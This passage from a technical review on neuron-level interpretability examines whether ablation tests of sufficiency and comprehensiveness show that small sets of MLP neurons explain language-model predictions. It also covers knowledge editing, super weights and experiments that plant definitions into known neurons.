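Arora and colleagues imply in their definitions that attention stays on during these tests, though they don't say so outright. A circuit made of MLP neurons has only MLP neurons as its nodes, and the test replaces only the nodes outside the circuit, so the attention layers still run, but on a residual stream that the replacements have changed.

In "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is the second word, but the model predicts the verb at the fifth, and only attention can carry the subject's number between those positions. The neurons in a 500-node circuit for this pattern are consistent with this. At "secretaries" and "near", they are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", they are mostly in the last layers and respond to the form of the upcoming verb.

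So the 200 neurons are sufficient only together with the attention layers. Normalising the scores doesn't remove this condition, and it hides how well the model does with every neuron replaced. Suppose the correct verb's logit is ahead by 4.0 in the intact model and by 3.0 with every neuron replaced. A set gets perfect scores if the lead is 4.0 when only its neurons are kept and 3.0 when only they are replaced, although the model would predict the right verb without it. The scores measure how much of the neurons' contribution the set accounts for, but not how large that contribution is.

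A stricter test would also turn off most of the attention heads, so a set of neurons that passes it depends on far less of the model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses this kind of test in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. It finds the heads and MLP layers that matter for recognising repeated sequences, then keeps only the top-ranked neurons in those layers and ablates everything else.

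### Neurons compared with learned features

In an earlier comparison, Chen and colleagues found that turning off features from sparse autoencoders lowered the probability of factual answers much more than turning off neurons did. Arora and colleagues compared how many units a circuit needs, and found that circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of features with integrated gradients but about the same size with RelP. Chen and colleagues chose neurons with a variant of integrated gradients, which may explain part of the advantage they found for features.

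Circuit size also depends on which numbers count as neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of individual coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, after the projection back to the residual stream, had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of MLP neurons. Earlier studies used these output coordinates when comparing neurons with features, which made neurons look worse than they are.

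Mueller and colleagues also found in their benchmark that features do no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector. In one test, they replaced chosen coordinates of the residual stream with their values from another input and checked whether the answer changed as a simple algorithm predicted. When the aim was to locate the answer itself on easy science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the answer changed as predicted in 85% of cases for coordinates and 74% for features. This is evidence against assuming that features are better units, but it is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

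RelP also did well on the benchmark's other part, which tests circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, its circuits had an average distance of 0.08 from the intact model's behaviour, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. That supports using RelP to rank components, but a whole MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so the result can't show that a few neurons would be enough.

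### A model with few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories with a restriction that makes its neurons easier to study. The model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, but at each token position only the eight most active neurons in a layer keep their activations, and the rest are set to zero. Each neuron therefore has to specialise, and most respond to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

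Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. They ranked the neurons by how much each affected this probability, then searched for a small set that could preserve it with all other neurons set to zero. A set of 11 neurons kept 96% of the probability, and turning off only those 11 left 20%. Some of the 11 respond to words in the prompt, some respond to a character being hungry, and some promote verbs such as "eat".

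They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of all 16 prompts, a set of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability. The median size of these sets was 12. The table shows four of them, each the smallest that reached 95%.

| Next word | Neurons | Probability kept with only these on | Probability kept with these off |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| eat | 11 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
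| treasure | 12 | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| mirror | 3 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

All four sets do well on sufficiency, but only those for "table" and "eat" also do well on comprehensiveness. If passing the comprehensiveness test means leaving at most 20% of the probability, 9 of the 15 sets pass both tests. When every set has 20 neurons, the sets for 10 of the 16 prompts pass both.

Korznikov and colleagues explain cases like "mirror" by redundancy. But their percentages are simple ratios to the intact model's probability, and subtracting the probability that remains when every neuron is off could change the explanation. The intact model gives "mirror" a probability of 0.999. If it gave 0.01 with no neurons, the normalised scores would be 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.90 for completeness, which would indicate redundancy. If it gave 0.90 with no neurons, the scores would be 0.61 and 0.04. In that case the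 three neurons would have no substitute, and the model would still predict the word without them because it can do so with almost no help from neurons.

The random baseline is also weaker than it looks. Turning off 11 random neurons leaves 99.8% of the probability of "eat", but at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active on a prompt of roughly ten tokens. A random set of 11 would contain no active neuron about nine times out of ten, so turning it off would usually change nothing. Drawing the 11 from the active neurons would be a fairer comparison. The set for "eat" is still small compared with those 400, at about 3%, but that is a hundred times its share of all 40,960.

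Testing with zeros suits this model better than most, because nearly every neuron is at zero nearly all the time, which makes zero a normal value for each of them. Setting almost all of them to zero at once is still unusual, because the model normally has 40 active neurons at each position.

### Groups that recur on many prompts

Korznikov and colleagues searched for a new set on each prompt, while Shilov and colleagues looked for groups in Llama 3.1 8B that work together on many prompts. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest gradient scores at the last position. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then divided them into groups with a clustering algorithm. They tested the groups on another ten million prompts.

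One of these groups is the set for "an", which passed the sufficiency test with only six of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers it spans. Turning off these six greatly changed the predictions, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while turning off six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

The 4.99 is larger than the 3.15 for turning off nearly all the neurons in those layers. As with OPT-125m on AVeriTeC, a likely reason is that large contributions cancel out.

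Shilov and colleagues also found that turning off any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, while turning off several does a lot. They compare the group to a vote. Testing the neurons one at a time would not have shown that the model depends on them.

Four neurons outside the group also stayed on in the sufficiency test because they are important on so many prompts. Arora and colleagues independently excluded 12 neurons from some of their circuits for a similar reason. Three of the four are among those 12, which supports the view that they aren't specific to "an".

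Small groups like this one explain only a minority of predictions. For 10.3% of the test prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that passed all their tests in at least one layer. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed across at least 12 layers. These percentages may be low partly because the search missed some groups, but many predictions may also depend on too many neurons for any small group to pass.

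*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests another reason. It compares circuits for 1,000 examples across six tasks, including addition and science questions. Ablating a task's own neurons hurts performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons, so the circuits are specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recur across examples of one task make up only a small part of each example's circuit. A set that explains one answer well may therefore do little to explain another. Sets may carry over unusually well between examples of agreement, because the sentences differ so little.

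### Models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. They trained models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for small circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

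Their test covers more of the model than the others. Besides MLP neurons, it can remove coordinates inside the attention layers and the places where each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It replaces each part outside the circuit with its average over the training data, at all token positions. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts, including two MLP neurons. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. An attention head then carries that information to the end of the string.

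For tasks like this one, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. In one circuit, the model decides how to close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that longer lists would weaken this signal and cause mistakes, and the intact model did make them. This is evidence for the circuit that neither test could provide.

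But the way they choose circuits makes the sufficiency test easier to pass. They train a mask, a set of switches that turn parts of the model on or off, to do well on the task with as few parts as possible. Training can find a combination of parts that solves the task differently from the intact model. A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found several signs of this.

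In one experiment, the mask had to make the model continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model never learned this nonsense task, but a circuit with about 30 parts solved it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 parts. Some parts also had a different role in the circuit than in the intact model. For example, one responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the intact model.

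Another experiment compared the circuits with the model on new kinds of sentences. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. All the sentences used to train the mask had a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the intact model gave the right word a probability of 0.81 on average. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they used the shortcut instead of the model's method.

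Layer normalisation made such circuits easier to find because it scales up the remaining signal when most of the model is turned off, so a few parts with weak effects can determine the output. Circuits had to be much larger when the scaling was held at its value in the intact model.

These results concern masks, so they don't apply equally to every study. Korznikov and colleagues also search for a set that preserves the output, and they test it on the prompt they searched with, so their sufficiency results are open to the same objection. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their individual scores and don't optimise the set as a whole, which makes accidental solutions less likely. One reader of the replication suspects that the recent work on neurons has the same problem, because neurons outside the set can be chosen so that their effects cancel, but hasn't checked. The reader suggests ablating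 varying subsets of the neurons outside the set instead of always ablating them all, since a set that really produces the output should do so whichever of the others are on.

### How the designs differ

The table compares these studies with that of Yu and colleagues.

| | Yu and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
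| Model | Three fine-tuned classifiers with 125 to 560 million parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Small model with eight active neurons per layer | Small models with most weights at zero |
| Task | Fact-checking, inference, multiple choice | Singular or plural verb | Next token in ordinary text | Next word in children's stories | Two possible continuations of code |
| Selection method | Integrated gradients on each instance | RelP or integrated gradients, averaged over 300 pairs | Gradient scores, then clustering | Search on the tested prompt | Trained mask |
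| Set size | 1 kept or 100 removed | About 200, counted by position | Up to 128 | Median of 12 | 12 parts for quotation marks, including 2 neurons |
| Replacement value | Zero | Average, or zero in one experiment | Zero | Zero | Average |
| Baseline | Random neurons | No neurons kept | Group removed along with the other neurons in its layers | Random neurons, on one prompt | Circuits in ordinary models |
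| Outcome measure | Share of labels preserved | Normalised difference between logits | KL divergence | Ratio of probabilities | Loss on the task |

Set size could explain much of the difference on sufficiency. Good scores on subject-verb agreement took about 200 neurons, so a single neuron would probably do little there too. If so, the studies don't conflict, because Yu and colleagues never tested whether their top 100 neurons were sufficient.

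The high preservation rates of Yu and colleagues are close to 0 on the normalised scale. The outcome measure therefore explains why their result looked so different at first. It doesn't explain why the ranking did no better than chance, since that was true on both scales.

Other differences matter less. Arora and colleagues found good sets with integrated gradients too, and their comparison of methods came out the same with zeros as replacement values, so neither choice rules out small sets that pass. Leaving attention on doesn't either, since most of these studies left it on.

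The remaining differences are harder to separate because they occur together. Llama 3.1 8B is more than ten times as large as any of the three classifiers, and nobody had fine-tuned it on the labels in the test. The agreement task also depends on one feature of one noun, while a fact-check may depend on several sentences of evidence. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over many similar sentences, which reduces the errors in any one ranking. Yu and colleagues could not have done this for claims that have little in common.

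To test whether the task or the model explains the earlier results, one could fine-tune OPT-125m to label sentence openings as needing a singular or a plural verb, then run both tests with sets of 1 to 1,000 neurons. If a small set passed both, the difficulty of fact-checking would be the more likely explanation. If no small set did, the more likely explanation would be the model's size or the fine-tuning.

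## What a pass or a fail says about an explanation

The two tests show how a model behaves when some of its neurons are off, while an explanation of a prediction is a claim about what the model did with all of them on. Drawing a conclusion about the explanation from a test result therefore requires an extra premise, which can be false even if the test was run perfectly. Each of the four inferences below depends on such a premise.

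### From sufficient to faithful

1. With only these neurons on, the model makes the same prediction as before.
2. If the model makes the same prediction with only these neurons on, it relied on them for the original prediction.
3. Therefore, the neurons are a faithful explanation of the prediction.

The test establishes the first premise. The second premise is false whenever the model would make the same prediction with no MLP neurons on, for example because attention alone determines the answer. This probably happened often in the study by Yu and colleagues.

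Running the model with every neuron off closes this gap. If the prediction changes in that run and comes back when only the selected neurons are on, those neurons restored it. But this shows only that they can produce the prediction when the other neurons are off. The intact model may have produced it in another way. The trained masks that solved a nonsense task are an extreme case, because the model itself had never learned that task.

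Neurons can preserve a prediction without doing what they did in the intact model. Comparing their activations in the two runs would help to detect this. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 in the intact model but only 0.1 when the other neurons are off. If the model still makes the same prediction, the neuron can't be preserving it by doing what it did originally. If the activation stays close to 2.0, the neuron at least adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream in both runs.

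Failing the sufficiency test is weak evidence against an explanation. Most of the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement would probably fail if tested alone, but each can still be part of a correct explanation.

### From unnecessary to unfaithful

1. With these neurons off, the prediction stays the same.
2. If the neurons had contributed to the prediction, it would have changed.
3. Therefore, the neurons didn't contribute, and an explanation that names them is unfaithful.

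The second premise is false if other parts of the model can do the same job, as in the OR network and in self-repair. If those parts were inactive in the original run and took over only after the ablation, the explanation was right, because the selected neurons produced the original behavior without them. If those parts were active alongside the selected neurons from the start, the explanation is right about the selected neurons but leaves out the other parts.

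Comparing what the rest of the model contributes before and after the ablation can sometimes distinguish these cases. A backup that was inactive starts contributing only after the ablation. If the other contributions stay the same and a classifier's margin shrinks without reaching zero, there is no backup, and the neurons contributed too little to determine the label.

Pythia-410m kept almost all its predictions when its 100 top-ranked neurons were turned off. Integrated gradients may have ranked the wrong neurons highly, other neurons may have made up for the loss, or the top-ranked neurons may have contributed too little to change a label. The result doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that turning off these neurons isn't enough to change those predictions.

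### From necessary to explanatory

1. With these neurons off, the prediction changes.
2. If turning off neurons changes a prediction, those neurons explain it.
3. Therefore, these neurons explain the prediction.

A language model needs its token embeddings to answer any question, but they are a poor explanation of why it answered "Dublin". *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) leaves embeddings out of its search for the parts of a model that memorise a text, because embeddings aren't specific to any one text.

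Some much smaller parts of a model are just as unspecific. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Mengxia Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and leave it unable to generate text. They also found that in Llama-7B, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight damage.

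In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked whether the same weights matter for different inputs. They ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in activation. Nine positions appeared for every sample. Zeroing the super weights increased the model's perplexity by a factor of 3,663 and lowered its accuracy on four-option questions from about 61% to 27%, close to guessing.

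The effect may not occur in every model. Subramanian and colleagues saw a similar collapse in four other models when they zeroed the weights at the positions the 2024 study had identified. In five more models, they zeroed weights chosen by size instead, with no measurable effect. Those five may still have super weights that a search by size misses.

Most super weights are in the second matrix of an MLP layer, where each is one number in one neuron's value vector. Setting that neuron's activation to zero removes the contribution of the whole vector, including the super weight. The neuron would therefore probably pass a comprehensiveness test on a question about Ireland, a fact-check and a line of Python, without explaining why the model gave any of those answers. Whole MLPs can be this important too. Some models select among separate MLPs, called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts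 Large Language Models* describes a very small number of experts that are crucial to the model's computation.

Attribution methods can pick neurons that have a general role. Balogh had identified 27 such neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small before ranking that layer's neurons for 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were among the 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh notes that chance is an easy baseline to beat, since neurons with a large general influence are bound to score highly.

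### Checking the effect on unrelated inputs

A comprehensiveness test needs a control for general damage, in which the same neurons are turned off on unrelated inputs. Chang and colleagues included this control in a test on passages that models had memorised from their training data. They gave the model the start of a passage, turned off the neurons that a method had selected for that passage, and counted how many of the following tokens the model still got right. They then measured how turning off the same neurons affected the other memorised passages.

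They compared five ways of choosing neurons. Two come from network pruning and learn a mask over all the neurons at once. One of these, Hard Concrete, trains the mask to keep as few neurons on as possible while the model still produces the passage. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in GPT2-XL when they turned off 0.5% of the neurons, or about 1,500. The last column, which is not from the paper, divides the first number by the second.

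| How they chose the neurons | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (mask) | 57.1 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Slimming (mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 | 9 |
| Zeroing each neuron alone | 46.1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Raw activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All five methods therefore find neurons that matter much more for the target than for other passages. Hard Concrete erases more of the target than integrated gradients but does proportionally more damage to other passages, so the two are about equally specific. Both are less specific in Pythia-6.9B, where the ratio is about 4 for Hard Concrete and 7 for integrated gradients.

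Zeroing each neuron alone measures its effect directly, but it doesn't produce the most effective group. Chang and colleagues conclude that individual effects don't reliably predict the effect of removing many neurons together. They suggest that the masks do better because they take many neurons into account at the same time.

The control also depends on which inputs count as unrelated. In GPT2-XL, turning off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar confusion. The method may have failed to isolate the right neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several related texts. Damage to other addresses could therefore help show what the neurons do, while damage to every input would suggest that they do something general. A useful control would include both related and unrelated inputs and report the results separately.

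Chang and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL and turned them off, either spread across the layers or all in one layer. Spreading them out erased more of the target passage than concentrating them in any single layer except layer 1, where turning off neurons also greatly damaged the other passages. Without the check on other passages, layer 1 would have looked like the best place to find the memorised text.

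The control should also measure probabilities or perplexity, because accuracy alone can make a badly damaged model look mostly intact. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### From both tests to stored knowledge

1. The neurons pass both tests, and turning them off does little damage to unrelated predictions.
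2. Neurons that meet these conditions store the knowledge behind the prediction.
3. Therefore, the knowledge is in these neurons.

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow, because neurons can pass both tests by relaying information from somewhere else. The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B are an example. In "The secretaries near the cars", the information that the subject is plural comes from the prompt. The model needs the neurons to get from that information to "have", but they don't store that information. They may store the rule that plural subjects take "have", but the tests give the same result whether or not they do.

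Niu and colleagues tested the idea that knowledge neurons store facts by applying the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, where there is no fact to store. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", to look for neurons linked to the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those". In BERT, the method identified a plural neuron for every noun after "these" or "those", and a singular neuron for 93% of the nouns after "this" and 75% after "that". It identified neither neuron for nouns of the opposite number.

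Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that hadn't been part of the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but can also precede other nouns, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

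Zeroing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice between the right word and the wrong one. BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

This result is open to the same objection as any failed comprehensiveness test, because BERT may have other neurons for grammatical number that can replace the ones Niu and colleagues turned off. The response to "scattered" is better evidence, since backup neurons can't explain it. The two neurons also don't meet the first premise of the inference, because turning them off seldom changes the choice and Niu and colleagues don't report keeping only these two on. Their study is a stronger argument against treating every neuron the method finds as stored knowledge than against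 neurons that pass both tests.

Chen and colleagues found that a fact's neurons often change with the wording of the question. They think the assumption behind the inference is too rigid and neglects attention. Balogh tested more directly whether a neuron's activation carries a fact. If it does, copying the activation into another prompt should transfer the fact. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about the other's. The probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. The test covered only five pairs and one layer, so it is an illustration at most.

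### What successful edits show

The best evidence that neurons store facts comes from interventions that affect one fact and leave others alone. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) summarises findings that suppressing or amplifying knowledge neurons changes how the model expresses a fact, and that intervening on them can edit the fact without fine-tuning. In BERT, suppressing the neurons for a relation mostly damaged that relation, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the effect well. This is good evidence that the model depends on those neurons for those facts, but neurons that only carried the facts from elsewhere would produce the same result.

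Edits seem to go further, because they replace the old fact with a new one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where a fact seems to be. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. To locate a fact, they used the corrupt-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues on a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They then edited the same fact at different layers with ROME, a method that changes the second matrix of one MLP layer. They measured success as

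rewrite score = (p(new answer after) − p(new answer before)) / (1 − p(new answer before))

For example, an edit that raises the probability that a university in Madrid is in Sweden from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98 = 0.90.

The correlation between how much of the answer a layer restored and its rewrite score was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits. It should have been positive if edits worked best where the fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores. The amount restored explained 1.6% on its own, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

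The main numbers may make the point look stronger than it is. The average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little for a fact's location to predict. However, they repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

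Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that where a fact is stored and where to edit it are different questions, not that the methods for locating facts give wrong results. They tested whole layers, so the findings don't show how well a ranking of single neurons predicts where edits will work.

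Wang and Veitch (2024), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best possible edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

Weights that matter greatly to a model can also be a bad place to edit it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super weights (here, the largest weights) in OLMo-1B, the model's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%.

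It is also unclear whether successful edits change the model's knowledge. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Editing with knowledge neurons was even less reliable. In results Niu and colleagues cite, it produced the new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

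This leads Hase and colleagues to suspect that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree and think it will help once researchers look beyond the MLP layers to the whole circuit, including attention.

### Planting information in known neurons

Disputes about storage are hard to settle in ordinary models because nobody knows where the facts are. Chang and colleagues solved this by putting new information in places they had chosen themselves. They took 156 definitions of people and things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they:

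1. Chose a small share of the model's value vectors at random, across all its layers.
2. Trained only those vectors on the definition, with every other weight frozen, until the model had memorised it.
3. Asked each attribution method to find the neurons that the vectors belong to.
4. Calculated recall, the share of those neurons that the method found.

All five methods beat random choice by a wide margin. When the definition was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could name 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models, while random choice would find 0.5%. Integrated gradients did about as well as zeroing each neuron alone, and usually better than raw activation. But the masks beat integrated gradients in nearly every comparison, Slimming in all 24 and Hard Concrete in 23. Yu and colleagues might therefore have found more important neurons with a mask.

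A method can have high recall even if most of the neurons it selects are wrong. If it names five times as many neurons as there are to find, and finds 80% of them, 16% of the neurons it names are right. Some misses may also be unavoidable. If a neuron is hardly active on the definition, its value vector contributes little there, however much training changed it, but the neuron still counts as a right answer.

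The five methods ranked in the same order here as in the test on memorised passages, which suggests that turning neurons off is a reasonable way to compare methods when the true location is unknown. The experiment also supports the objection to edits, because training could put a definition into small sets of neurons chosen at random. Being able to write a fact into some neurons is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored there before.

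Later studies have built on both ideas. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a study of isolating memorisation during training, reused the code for Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to find memorising neurons after training. Mueller and colleagues test methods on a model with a known circuit and score them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen part of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen part outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike recall, this score falls when a method ranks irrelevant parts highly. Their test covers connections between larger components, not single MLP neurons.

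Researchers could also test the fourth inference on models with planted definitions. They could search for small sets of neurons that pass both tests on the definition, then count how many of those neurons they had trained to plant it. If sets with few trained neurons often passed, passing both tests would be poor evidence of storage. Even if the passing sets consisted mostly of trained neurons, the result might not hold for ordinary facts, which a model learns over a long training run with all its weights free to change.

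### The exact claims

A precise claim about a test includes the layers and token positions, the replacement value, the measure and the baseline. For Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test, the claim would be "When all the MLP neurons in scope except one are set to zero, OPT-125m keeps 88% of its verdicts on AVeriTeC if the remaining neuron is the top-ranked one, and 87% if it is a random one." "In scope" is vague because Yu and colleagues don't specify the layers or positions. For comprehensiveness, the claim would be "Zeroing the 100 neurons ranked highest by integrated gradients changes 32% of OPT-125m's verdicts on AVeriTeC, compared with 0.07% for 100 random neurons."

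The table leaves out these details and gives the strongest claim that each kind of result supports.

| Result | Claim |
|---|---|
| The prediction stays the same with only the set on. | "The model can make this prediction without the other neurons in scope." |
| The same, and the prediction changes with no neurons on. | "With the rest of the model running, these neurons are enough to restore the prediction." |
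| The prediction changes with only the set on. | "These neurons are not enough by themselves, but they may be part of what is." |
| The prediction stays the same with the set off. | "The model can make this prediction without these neurons, whether or not it used them." |
| The prediction changes with the set off. | "Turning off these neurons changes the prediction, possibly by damaging the model in general." |
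| The same, with little effect on unrelated inputs. | "The model depends on these neurons more for this prediction than for the unrelated inputs in the test." |
| The set passes both tests, with both controls. | "With the rest of the model running, these neurons are enough for the prediction, and the model needs them for it more than for the unrelated inputs in the test." |
| An edit to the neurons changes the answer. | "Changing these neurons can change the answer, and changing others might do so too." |
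| A method finds planted information. | "This method can find information that training has put into a few known neurons." |
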